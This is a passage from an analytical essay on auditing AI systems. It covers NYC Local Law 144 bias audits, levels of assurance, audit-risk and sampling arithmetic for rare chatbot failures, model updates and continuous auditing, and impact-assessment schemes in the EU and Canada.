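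Most readers will compare these ratios with 0.8, the threshold in the "four-fifths rule". US federal agencies generally treat a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the rule is not the legal standard for discrimination, and that the federal agency responsible for equal employment calls it "merely a rule of thumb". Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, although other discrimination laws still apply.

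### What a correct ratio leaves out

An impact ratio, even an accurate one, doesn't measure how well a tool chooses employees. A tool that selected applicants at random would have ratios close to 1, given enough applicants. A tool with a ratio of 0.70 could still be a good predictor of performance. To assess how well a tool predicts performance, the auditor would need to compare its choices with how people later did in the job, which the law doesn't require.

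A high ratio does not make the tool lawful either. An employer that rejects one person because of race has discriminated, even if its overall ratio is high. The hiring tool in the first section had corrected selection rates of 13.9% for women and 17% for men, a ratio of 0.82. That passes the four-fifths rule, but with 54,000 applicants the gap is far too large to be due to chance. The ratios required by the law do not cover age or disability, so a tool that rejects everyone over 50 could still have high ratios.

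Federal policy is also unsettled. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* that, according to a June 2026 federal memo, enforcement against unequal outcomes contradicts Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination. If the report is right, federal agencies may give a low ratio less weight than they once did, though the arithmetic in an employer's audit would not change.

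For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the law replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median. The impact ratio is 1. If the employer then interviews only the ten highest scorers and all ten are men, the ratio is still 1, even though no women were interviewed.

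### The criterion audit

Lam and colleagues wrote their assurance framework while working as auditors under this law, and they sell audits that use the framework. They define a "criterion audit" as an independent outside evaluation of whether an algorithmic system meets the requirements of a "normative framework", such as a law or a standard. The auditor breaks those requirements down into conditions that evidence can confirm or refute, and the system complies only if it meets every condition.

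An audit against set criteria is stricter than a general review of risks. The criteria must be public, the auditors need standardized training and accreditation, and at least some of the results must be published. The published report must show whether the system met each criterion, the overall outcome, and the auditor's opinion. Lam and colleagues contrast this with an impact assessment, which might end in a ranked list of risks without a verdict.

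Their version for Local Law 144 has 14 main criteria. Eight concern the calculation, including which outcome counts as being selected and whether the differences are statistically significant. For example, the company must justify its choice between interview rates and hiring rates. The other six cover governance and risk assessment, neither of which the law mentions. Lam and colleagues added them because they think an auditor can't judge how rigorous a calculation is without knowing how the company decided what to calculate. One detailed requirement is that the person responsible for bias must have influence over changes to the product.

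These additions fill a gap, but some are too imprecise to meet the framework's own definition, which requires conditions that allow an "unambiguous opinion". For example, one criterion is whether the company showed "appropriate evaluation of relevant risks", and two competent auditors could easily disagree about that. The extra criteria also depend on the auditor's goodwill. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that little stops a competitor from offering an easier audit, or a company from shopping around for one.

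### Who complied with the law

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tried to measure compliance from a job applicant's position. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audit reports and candidate notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs.

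The students' searches and a follow-up survey found 18 employers with audit reports (5%) and 13 with notices (3%). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

These poor numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool is outside the rules. It might also have sent the notice by email or put the report somewhere obscure. An outsider who finds nothing cannot tell whether the employer had anything to publish, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance." Of the 26 employers that replied to the survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Whether the rules apply depends on how much weight an employer gives to a tool's output, so two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit.

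The same discretion makes the published results hard to interpret. Wright and colleagues collected 386 impact ratios, of which only nine, or about 2%, were below 0.8, although elsewhere they imply a figure of about 4%. The tools may be mostly fine, but auditors in a companion study said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with two low ratios before the search began. This doesn't prove that employers hid bad results, but they had good reason to, because a published ratio below 0.8 can help someone who wants to sue.

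Gerchick and colleagues later spent hundreds of hours searching for audits from July 2023 to early November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports. Their team includes staff of the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights campaign group. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is compatible with the earlier result because one report can contain dozens of ratios. None of the low ratios came from comparing men and women alone.

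The quality of the data was a bigger problem. Race or sex was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits, and in several cases for more applicants than it was known. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If *s* of the *n* known applicants in a group were selected, and another *x* applicants have no recorded group, then the group's true selection rate lies between:

> *s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

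In the invented example, 100 unknown applicants would put the selection rate for Black women between 12.7% and 21.8%. The lower figure assumes that all 100 are Black women whom the tool rejected, and the upper figure assumes that it selected them all. If the rate for White men stays at 20%, the impact ratio could be anything from 0.64 to 1.09.

On this calculation, 70% of the ratios in audits that disclosed the amount of missing data could be below 0.8. This is a worst case, since the applicants whose group is unknown are unlikely to all come from one group. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28%.

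Other audits had little connection to the employer's own hiring. The rules allow an auditor to pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. The rules also allow test data when there are too few real results, and about 16% of the reports used it. At least one audit used randomly generated applicant scores, so its ratios could not measure how the tool scored real applicants.

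### Enforcement and the law's current state

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies on complaints to enforce the law, and penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the department reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. They also phoned the city's 311 helpline to ask about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department.

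The helpline figure comes from a test of only 12 calls, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post that also says the department received only two complaints in two years. The comparison of the 32 companies is stronger evidence, because both sides looked at the same documents. The 17 problems were only potential, but such a large difference suggests either that the department's reviewers were careless or that the requirements are harder to apply than they look. The first explanation has some support, since the Comptroller found that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

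The department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* also reports this. They write for DCI Consulting, which conducts bias audits and stands to gain from stricter enforcement. The department promised to train its staff, route complaints properly and, where appropriate, ask for demonstrations of the tools. A demonstration could help with null compliance by showing an inspector how an employer actually uses the output.

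Local Law 144 is still in force in late 2026, and the department has more capacity to enforce it. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement, a larger budget and a new research division. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. However, most of the early activity it describes concerns prices and subscriptions, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144 when they published in 2025, so it is not yet clear that enforcement of the law will increase.

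More rules may follow, as the City Council held a hearing on ten AI bills in October 2026. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that several of the bills would require companies to meet standards that nobody had yet defined. The Chamber represents businesses that would prefer less regulation, but an auditor would also object to undefined standards.

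### Narrow and broad criteria

Lam and colleagues warn that if a law's requirements are too restrictive, the auditor ends up ticking boxes, and if they are too broad, companies can pass too easily. People often describe this as a trade-off in which narrow criteria produce verifiable but uninformative reports, while broadening them makes the reports informative but impossible to verify.

The experience in New York supports only part of this. The reports are uninformative, and Wright and colleagues found none with enough explanation to help a job applicant decide whether to apply. But many were also hard to verify. The most selected group has a ratio of 1 by definition, so no other group should exceed 1, yet Gerchick and colleagues found higher ratios in 54% of the audits, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the point of comparison. Even a one-line formula failed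 to produce the consistent results that the reliability test is meant to ensure.

A report based on broad criteria gives readers little information, even if it seems to cover everything that matters. If a report concludes that a chatbot has "appropriate safeguards", readers learn that one auditor was satisfied, but not what that auditor considered appropriate. Another auditor might have reached the opposite conclusion from the same evidence.

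An auditor can address the supposed trade-off by using several narrow criteria at once and giving a separate conclusion on each, even at different levels of assurance. For a hiring tool, one criterion could cover the impact ratio at the cut-off the employer uses, with a range to allow for missing data. Another could cover how well the scores predict job performance, and a third whether the employer investigates large gaps and acts on them. Each is specific enough to check, and an employer or applicant would learn far more from all three than from the ratio alone. The governance and risk criteria that Lam and colleagues added are a step in this direction.

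This would make audits more expensive, and someone would still have to choose the list. For hiring, decades of discrimination cases have shown what can go wrong, so a reasonably complete list seems achievable. Nobody has comparable experience with general-purpose chatbots. A chatbot could meet 20 well-written safety criteria and still be dangerous in a way no one thought to test. An auditor's report on such a system should therefore name the harms it covers and avoid the word "safe".

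## How much confidence does a report give, and for how long?

A clean report deserves more confidence if the auditor did more work, and less if the system has changed since. ISAE 3000 addresses the amount of work by defining two levels of assurance, limited and reasonable. It has far less guidance on changes to the system, which are probably the bigger problem for AI because a developer can replace a model within days of the auditor signing the report.

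### Limited and reasonable assurance

The IAASB's requirements for the two levels differ mainly as follows:

| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The auditor identifies areas where a material error is likely | The auditor identifies the risks of material error and assesses each one |
| Controls | The auditor considers how the company produced its figures | The auditor evaluates the relevant controls, checks that they exist, and in some cases tests whether they worked |
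| Evidence | Mostly questions to staff and comparisons of totals, with fewer items examined | More testing of individual items and more evidence from outside the company |
| Comparisons of figures | Quarterly totals may be enough, and the auditor may look only for odd trends | The auditor's expectations must be precise enough to reveal a material error |
| Conclusion | The auditor found nothing to suggest a material error | In the auditor's opinion, the claim is fairly stated |
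| Remaining risk | Higher, and different from one engagement to the next | Acceptably low, but not zero |

The earlier example of the lender shows how much the extra work can matter. The lender claimed that trained staff had reviewed every automated refusal within five days. An auditor working towards reasonable assurance found 440 exceptions, half of them from a backup system whose records never reached the main log.

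A limited assurance report on the same claim might have been clean. The auditor could have asked the head of the review team how the process works, compared the number of refusals with the number of reviews in each quarter, and read a few dozen files. The totals would have matched, because the backup's refusals were missing from the log and nobody had reviewed them. The auditor could then have truthfully written:

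> Based on this work, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the lender's claim is materially misstated.

As in any assurance engagement, the auditor would still have had to follow up signs of a material error, such as an employee's mention of the June outage. The IAASB gives the example of a test that finds a 9% error rate when the criteria allow 10%. This result meets the criteria, but so narrowly that the auditor may need to do more work.

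Limited assurance covers a wide range. At the bottom, it raises readers' confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential", and at the top it stops just short of reasonable assurance. Two limited assurance reports with identical conclusions can therefore rest on very different amounts of work. The IAASB also accepts that limited assurance is sometimes not worth having: if a wrong conclusion would hurt users badly enough, only reasonable assurance may be meaningful to them. A hospital choosing a diagnostic model could be in that position. (The lowest of the four levels that Brundage and colleagues propose for frontier developers is also called "limited assurance", but they define it differently.)

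### How readers interpret the two levels

The IAASB relies on the report to show readers how much work the auditor did. A limited assurance report must state that it gives substantially less assurance than a reasonable assurance report, and it must describe the work, usually in more detail. This helps only if readers take the description into account.

There is some evidence that readers of an assurance report don't adjust their confidence to the procedures it describes. In *Communicating Assurance Using Practitioner-Customized Procedures* (2020), Vera-Muñoz, Gaynor and Kinney gave people different versions of an assurance report on greenhouse gas emissions. Some versions included a procedure that is essential for reasonable assurance, and others said that the auditor had not done it. This made no significant difference to readers' confidence. Positive wording in the conclusion and the label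 "reasonable assurance" both raised it.

Readers notice whether assurance is limited or reasonable, but they may not adjust their confidence enough. In *Managing Expectations*, Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025) showed 117 MBA students, standing in for ordinary investors, and 110 experienced auditors a fictional electronics company's report on its water use, with either a limited or a reasonable assurance report attached. Both groups were less confident in the information when it had only limited assurance. They largely agreed about reasonable assurance, but the students trusted the limited assurance version significantly more than the auditors did.

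Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that the auditors' answers are a benchmark rather than the truth, and KPMG, which sells both kinds of assurance, helped fund the research. The experiment may understate the problem, because participants who misread the level of assurance had to try again before they could continue, while real investors don't have to. Both experiments used environmental reports, so the size of any gap for AI is unknown. Still, a company that buys limited assurance on its AI system could easily gain more trust than the auditor's work justifies, so it would make sense to state the level of assurance in the title of the report and in any press release about it.

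### Why neither level has a percentage

The IAASB holds that the level of assurance cannot ordinarily be quantified and that weighing the risks is a matter of professional judgement. It gives no confidence figures, such as 95% for reasonable assurance or 70% for limited assurance.

If a report gave a confidence figure of 95%, the figure would cover only the sampling, but most readers would assume it covered everything. An auditor can use statistics to calculate how likely it is that a random sample looks better than the records as a whole, but not how likely it is that an employee lied in an interview, someone deleted records before the auditor arrived, or the auditor misunderstood a file.

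The IAASB notes that technology can give auditors more persuasive evidence, which may over time raise what people expect from reasonable assurance in an audit. The lender's auditor could use a computer to check all 40,000 logged refusals for lateness. Once such checks are normal, a reader might reasonably object to an auditor who checks only 59 of them.

### The audit risk model

Auditors of company accounts do have a way of putting numbers on risk, at least for planning:

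> audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a claim would be materially wrong if the company had no controls. Control risk is the chance that the controls miss the error, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too.

Suppose the lender's auditor puts the inherent risk of the review claim at 80%, because tired reviewers fall behind, and control risk at 25%, because the software holds back most letters until someone has reviewed the case. The auditor wants an audit risk of 5%. The highest acceptable detection risk is then:

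> 5% ÷ (80% × 25%) = 25%

In 100 engagements like this, the claim would be materially wrong in 20 when the auditor arrived. The auditor would catch 15 of these and miss five. If the auditor decided not to rely on the controls at all, control risk would be 100% and detection risk could be no higher than 6.25%, so the auditor would have to do much more testing.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, includes a version of this model in its sampling standard, *AS 2315*. The standard splits detection risk into the chance that comparisons of figures and similar tests miss an error and the chance that detailed tests of individual items also miss it. If inherent risk is 100%, control risk is 50%, the comparisons have a 30% chance of missing the error and the target audit risk is 5%, the detailed tests can have a 33% chance of missing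 it. But the PCAOB warns that the model is not meant to be a complete mathematical formula.

Detection risk is easy to misjudge because it has to be estimated for the errors that got past the controls, which may be unusually hard to find. At the lender, the refusals that skipped review on the backup were also missing from the log, so sampling the log could not have found them, whatever detection risk the plan assumed.

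Audit risk differs from the chance that a clean report is wrong. If inherent risk and control risk were both truly 100%, the claim would certainly be wrong, and so would every clean report on it. But the model would still give an audit risk of 5% if the auditor caught 95% of the errors. Auditors who enter 100% usually do so as a precaution.

ISAE 3000's engagement risk has the same three components, but the IAASB does not multiply them, and it notes that some may not matter in a given engagement. Control risk is a useful idea when a company reports figures about its performance, but less so when the claim is about a control, such as "our filter blocks requests for bomb-making instructions", because there may be no second control to catch an error in the claim. Control risk also matters less in limited assurance.

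The audit risk model can still guide an auditor's reasoning about AI, because weak controls still call for more testing, but it can't be used to calculate the risk. An auditor who has seen hundreds of payroll systems has some basis for estimating how often they go wrong. Nobody has that kind of record for claims about a new AI model, so a figure for inherent risk would be close to a guess, as would the other two figures it is multiplied by.

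### What a clean sample supports

The sampling part of the risk is the part an auditor can calculate. If a share *p* of the lender's refusals are exceptions, the chance that a random sample of *n* refusals contains none is approximately:

> (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 5% of refusals were exceptions, the chance of drawing a sample of 59 with no exceptions would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. At higher exception rates, the chance would be even lower. Auditors therefore say that a sample of 59 with no exceptions gives 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. A sample of 58 is slightly too small, because the chance is 5.1%.

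The PCAOB uses almost the same numbers. If an auditor can tolerate a 5% exception rate and finds no exceptions in 60 items, the risk that the true rate is higher may be acceptably low. With two or more exceptions, the auditor may conclude that the risk is too high. Two in 60 is only 3.3%, but if the true rate were exactly 5%, about 42% of samples of that size would contain two exceptions or fewer.

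A sample of 59 would have been far too small for the lender. Finding 59 clean refusals supports only a rate below 5%, or 2,000 of the 40,000 refusals, and the auditor had decided that 400 would be material. The true rate, including the backup's refusals, was 1.1%, so even a random sample of 59 from a complete list would have been clean about half the time. To support a rate below 1%, the auditor would need 299 clean refusals, or 138 under the audit risk model if the auditor relies on the controls and accepts a detection risk of 25%.

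All of this assumes that every refusal could have been sampled. The PCAOB requires this and notes that an auditor cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones.

### Rare failures

An error rate of 1% might be tolerable for late reviews, but not for a chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent. A chatbot that has a million conversations a day and gives a dangerous answer in one of every 100,000 will give ten such answers a day. The same formula shows how many clean trials an auditor would need to rule out failure rates of different sizes:

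| Failure rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Clean independent trials needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

Dividing three by the failure rate gives the approximate number of trials needed if none fail. For a rate of one in 100,000, that is 300,000 trials. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 474,000.

Judging a chatbot's answers to 300,000 prompts is harder than running the prompts. At one minute per answer, one person would need 5,000 hours, about two and a half years of full-time work. The auditor could use another AI model as the grader, but would then have to account for the grader's mistakes. If the grader missed half of the dangerous answers, the auditor would need 600,000 answers marked as clean for the same confidence.

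The trials also have to be independent. An auditor could write 300 prompts and have software reword each one 1,000 times, producing 300,000 prompts. If the chatbot treats all the rewordings of a prompt alike, this amounts to 300 trials and only supports a claim that the failure rate is below 1%. The effective number of trials is probably somewhere between 300 and 300,000, and it is hard to say where.

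### Test prompts and future use

A more basic problem is that the calculation applies only to random samples, and somebody usually chooses the prompts in a safety test. They might come from a public benchmark, a list of harms in the company's policy, or experts trying to break the system. The results describe how the chatbot handles those prompts, but its failure rate in real use depends on what people type.

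A chatbot's failure rate in testing can differ greatly from its rate in real use. Imagine that a chatbot passes 10,000 test prompts, all in English. If those prompts were a random sample of its conversations, the result would support a failure rate below about one in 3,300. But if 2% of real conversations are in other languages, and the chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one of every 20 of those, its overall failure rate is at least one in 1,000, more than three times that limit. Tests can also overstate the rate. If experts succeed with 5% of their attacks, that doesn't show that 5% of ordinary conversations are dangerous.

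Drawing conversations at random from the company's logs would solve part of this. If the logs are complete, a random sample of last month's conversations supports a conclusion about last month. The sample cannot include next month's conversations, so to extend the conclusion, the auditor needs a separate argument that people will keep using the chatbot in much the same way. That argument may be reasonable for a tool that sorts invoices, but it is much weaker for a public chatbot, because someone may publish a new way around its safeguards tomorrow and thousands of people may copy it.

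Chosen prompts still belong in an audit, because a random sample of conversations may include no questions about nerve agents. Financial auditors already combine the two methods. Under the PCAOB's standard, the auditor examines every item that is too risky to leave to sampling, samples from the rest, and projects only the sample's results onto the remaining items. An AI auditor could similarly test the most dangerous requests thoroughly and take a separate sample of real conversations. The report should give the two results separately, because their average would mean very little.

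### A date or a period

An assurance report can cover a single date or a period. A SOC 2 Type 1 report, for example, covers the design of the controls on a particular date, and a Type 2 report also covers how well they worked over several months.

The IAASB notes that assurance over a period is generally harder to obtain, and the lender's case shows why it is also more useful. If the auditor had reported only on whether unreviewed refusal letters were blocked on 31 December, the main system would have passed despite the weekend in June, which a report on the whole year had to include.

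A report covering a period can hide a change within it, though. Suppose a chatbot answers 0.5% of questions wrongly for eight months, and then an update raises this to 2% for the remaining four. If it gets the same number of questions each month, the rate for the year is 1%. A claim of "no more than 1%" would be true, but new customers would get a chatbot with a 2% error rate. Reporting each version separately would be better. The IAASB's guidance allows the report to explain changes that make one period hard to compare with the next, but it doesn't specifically cover new model versions.

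Neither form covers the future. An auditor's conclusion about a process normally applies only up to the end of the reporting period. The evidence is also older than the date on the report suggests. The lender measures accuracy on loans that are six months old, so a bank that reads the 2025 report in November 2026 is relying partly on loans from July 2024.

### After the report

The auditor has no duty to keep checking after signing the report, but cannot ignore a fact that emerges later and might have changed the report if known then. Responses can include discussing the fact with the company and taking further action.

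For an AI system, this rule separates two situations that may look the same to a customer. If someone finds the backup's records a month after the auditor signs, the report was wrong from the start, and the auditor must respond. If the supplier instead installs a worse model at that point, the report is still correct about the old one, so the auditor need not do anything and may never hear about the change.

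After a model update, the old conclusion still applies to the version the auditor examined, but that version may no longer be in use. Evidence about the company's procedures can stay relevant after an update better than evidence about the model. If the auditor found that the company tested each of last year's 12 versions before release, a reader has some reason to expect that it tested the thirteenth, but doesn't know how the thirteenth performed.

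A system can also change while its version number stays the same, which Brundage and colleagues call "configuration drift". A company can rewrite the standing instructions the model receives with every request, loosen a filter, let the model search the web, or send some users' questions to a different model. Brundage and colleagues warn that such changes can greatly affect how easily people can misuse the system even when they look modest, and that an accurate conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. A useful report would identify the whole configuration the auditor tested and explain how the auditor knew that customers were getting the same one.

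Repeating the full set of tests after every change would soon become impractical. A company that updates its chatbot weekly and wants to rule out a failure rate of one in 100,000 each time would need more than 15 million trials a year, all without a failure.

### Continuous auditing

In continuous auditing, the auditor collects evidence all the time and reports on events as they happen or shortly afterwards. According to the IAASB, the idea emerged in the late 1980s, and the American and Canadian accountancy institutes published the first formal guidance in 1999. Cloud computing has made continuous auditing much more practical, because software can now collect and analyze a client's data without an auditor on site.

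The auditor's software could receive a copy of every refusal from the lender, along with the supplier's count of applications scored, and compare the two every hour. The numbers would have stopped matching on the weekend of the outage, and the auditor could have asked about the mismatch on Monday instead of discovering it months later.

The IAASB states that its standards "do not contemplate a continuous audit approach". It gives the issue low priority and plans only to gather information and monitor whether the practice spreads. It accepts, however, that wide adoption might eventually require larger revisions than any it is now considering. Its discussion is mainly about audits of accounts, but ISAE 3000 is no better suited to continuous assurance. Under that standard, the auditor dates the report after collecting the evidence and obtains a signed letter from management as close to that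 date as practicable, which is not practical to repeat every hour.

An auditor could come fairly close to continuous assurance within the existing rules by monitoring all year and issuing an ordinary report each quarter. A live badge on the company's website would be harder. The IAASB allows auditors to use symbols only if a written report is readily available alongside them, for example through a link. A badge that stayed green between reports would suggest a conclusion the auditor had not yet reached.

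Constant checking also produces false alarms. Suppose a person has to judge each conversation, so the auditor draws 59 at random every week and investigates if any of them is bad. A chatbot with a failure rate of 0.5% is well within a 5% limit but would set off an alarm about one week in four. The auditor could raise the threshold, but would then miss more real problems.

The auditor's independence is also at risk if the lender starts to rely on the auditor's alerts to catch missed reviews, because the auditor is then in effect running one of the lender's controls and will later have to judge how well it worked. The IAASB lists self-review among the threats to an auditor's objectivity. One solution is for the lender to run the monitoring and the auditor to test it, but then the auditor has to make sure nobody can switch it off or edit the results.

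### Expiry conditions and event-triggered reviews

Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings carry explicit conditions and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. They would combine this with automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest, reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and periodic in-depth audits of things that change slowly, such as governance.

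Expiry conditions are easy to add and would prevent some obvious mistakes. For example, the lender's accuracy conclusion might be valid for current decisions only while version 3.1 is in use. The supplier replaced that version in September 2025, so the conclusion would already have expired when the auditor signed in April 2026.

The conditions are hard to choose. If any change ends the report's validity, reports on frequently updated systems will nearly always be out of date, and readers will learn to ignore the warning. If only "major" changes count, the company has an incentive to call every change minor, and a dozen small changes may together matter more than one new model. Some important changes are gradual, with no single event to mark them. A recession could make the lender's model less accurate even though nobody had touched it. A fixed expiry date would help with slow changes like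 this, and certifiers already make regular surveillance visits for a similar reason.

Someone also has to notice when a condition fails. The company knows first, but it has the most to lose from announcing it. ISAE 3000 does not require the auditor to keep checking, so the contract would have to require the company to report changes and, ideally, allow the auditor to inspect the change log without warning. Old copies of a report stay in circulation after it lapses, so readers would need a public register to check its status.

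Letting a report expire protects readers from relying on old evidence, but they need a review after an update to get new evidence. A quick review can only cover common failures. If the auditor draws 3,000 conversations at random from the first days of a new version and finds no failures, that supports a failure rate below about one in 1,000 for those days. This could be enough for a tool that drafts marketing emails. For a chatbot that might help someone make a weapon, the auditor would also have to repeat the tests for that danger, and it would be safer for the company to wait for the results before releasing the update.

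## Can an impact assessment or a public report be assured?

Parts of both can be assured. An impact assessment is an organisation's own study of how an AI system may affect people, and it usually mixes a record of the work done, facts about the system and predictions. A developer's public safety report contains the same mixture. An auditor might conclude that the organisation followed a prescribed process, that the stated facts are accurate and complete, or that the judgement about future effects is sound. Evidence is easiest to obtain for the first conclusion and hardest for the third.

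### Three possible conclusions

Suppose the lender from the earlier example writes an impact assessment before it starts using a new credit model. Its procedure requires it to describe the people affected, consult its complaints team and get approval from the risk committee. The auditor can check all this from the dated drafts, emails and minutes produced during the process. But the lender can follow the procedure badly. It would still meet the consultation requirement if the complaints team received the document an hour before the deadline and replied "fine".

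The assessment also states that 9% of applicants are over 65 and that the model was as accurate for them in testing as for everyone else. The auditor has to check both claims against the raw records. The auditor also has to find out whether the lender left out worse results for other groups it tested.

Finally, the lender predicts that the model is unlikely to shut older people out of credit. The auditor can examine the reasoning, but there are no records yet of how the model affects them. Even the eventual outcome may not show whether the prediction was sound, because a 10% estimate of the chance of serious harm could have been reasonable even if the harm occurs. Someone would need dozens of similar predictions to see whether the lender's 10% risks come true about 10% of the time.

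Readers mostly care about an impact assessment's prediction, and they may wrongly think it has been assured. An assurance report that the lender "carried out its impact assessment in accordance with its procedure" covers only the process, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that the model is harmless.

### What the impact assessment schemes require

| Scheme | Who does the assessment | Outside check required |
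|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Any organisation that chooses to | None |
| Article 27 of the EU AI Act | Public bodies and some private deployers of high-risk systems | None, but the deployer must notify an authority of the results |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Federal departments | Peer review, except for projects at the lowest impact level |

**ISO/IEC 42005** covers when to carry out an assessment, who is responsible for it, and what to document, including unintended uses and foreseeable misuse. It also covers approval and later monitoring. ISO/IEC (2025) describes the document as guidance, so an organisation can't fail it as it could fail a set of requirements. An auditor who wanted to use it as criteria would first have to make it more specific. For example, the auditor might replace "foreseeable misuse" with a condition that the lender considered every kind of misuse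 in its complaints records from the past three years.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires certain deployers to assess the effects of a high-risk system on fundamental rights before they first use it. According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.27*, a vendor's summary, the assessment describes the context, the people affected, the specific risks, the human oversight and what the deployer will do if the risks materialize. The deployer then sends a completed template to the market surveillance authority, under the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*. The article doesn't require the authority to approve or check the assessment. A recital reproduced by Springlex (2024) only suggests that deployers "could involve" independent experts and representatives of the people affected. By contrast, the EU requires the largest online platforms to undergo independent audits, which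 cover their assessments of systemic risk.

According to *Article 27 fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, a deployer can also reuse an earlier assessment, or one by the system's provider, "in similar cases". An auditor would examine any such reuse closely. A provider may know its credit model well but know nothing about a particular lender's customers or how closely the lender's staff read the files.

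**Canada** requires the most checking. A federal department that wants to use an automated system in decisions about its clients must fill in an online questionnaire, and the weighted answers place the project at one of four impact levels. From level 2 up, outside experts must review the project, and the department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before launch. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* calls for at least one expert at levels 2 and 3, and at least two experts and two independent reports at level 4.

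The reviewer first checks the department's answers against the available information to confirm the impact level. If the answers need correcting, the reviewer should stop until the department has dealt with the problem. The reviewer then looks at matters such as data quality, fairness and security. The review covers the process and some of the facts, and gives the department an expert opinion on the risks.

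The review still falls short of an assurance engagement. Under the guide, the reviewer should assess the documents "without necessarily replicating the outputs", so a reviewer could accept the department's bias tests without rerunning them. The department chooses the reviewer, who may work elsewhere in the federal government. The guide also sets no level of assurance or materiality threshold, so two favorable reviews might involve very different amounts of work. However, the requirement for two independent reports at level 4 is stricter than anything in ISAE 3000.

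The department's own answers determine a project's impact level, and level 1 projects need no peer review. A department that wrongly scores a project at level 1 therefore avoids review by the person most likely to notice the error. An outsider might still catch it, because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to publish the results of every assessment.

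### How auditors handle predictions

Auditors have long examined how companies forecast profits and cash flows, without promising that the forecasts will come true. The most detailed rules for this kind of work on public non-financial reports are in ISSA 5000, the IAASB's new standard for assurance on sustainability information. Its text appears in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025).

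For reasonable assurance under ISSA 5000, an auditor must check that the company applied the reporting criteria properly to its forecast. The auditor must also do at least one of the following: test the company's method, assumptions and data; make an independent estimate; or look at what has happened since. For limited assurance, the auditor evaluates the method and any changes to it but doesn't always have to test the assumptions or the data.

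Suppose the lender predicts in its impact assessment that staff will overturn about 600 of the new model's expected 40,000 refusals next year, assuming the same 1.5% rate as last year. The multiplication is correct, but the auditor learns from the board's minutes that the lender is about to start offering student loans. The lender's plans show another 20,000 refusals from these, and staff overturned 4% to 6% of refusals in a pilot. That adds 800 to 1,200 overturned refusals, so the auditor's range is 1,400 to 1,800, and the auditor can object to the figure of 600 straight away.

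If the lender corrects its forecast to 1,600, the auditor may accept it. If a recession then pushed the true number to 3,000, that would not make the auditor's conclusion wrong. Antonis Diolas of the accountancy body ACCA says in The Accountant's *CAANZ, ACCA publish case study* that assurance relates to how the company prepared and disclosed the information, "not to whether future outcomes will ultimately be achieved".

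The auditor must also look for bias across the forecast as a whole, even if each judgement is reasonable on its own. This matters a great deal for AI risk estimates, which often multiply several uncertain numbers. If a developer understates each of four probabilities by 20% and multiplies them, the final risk estimate is 59% too low, even though the developer might be able to defend each probability.

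Standard-setters differ on how much confidence an auditor can give about assumptions. The AUASB, the Australian standard-setter, permits only limited assurance on the assumptions behind a financial forecast. ISSA 5000 allows reasonable assurance on a report that contains forecasts, but the auditor must describe any significant limits on what the forecasts can show.

These methods work best when there is some history to go on. The lender has last year's overturned refusals and a pilot. A developer that predicts its model won't help anyone cause a catastrophe has no comparable record, and it is predicting the behavior of strangers who will try to get around its safeguards. An auditor could check that the developer considered the obvious kinds of attack and didn't ignore its own test results. I doubt an auditor could say much more about whether the prediction is sound.

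### ISSA 5000 as a model for AI reports

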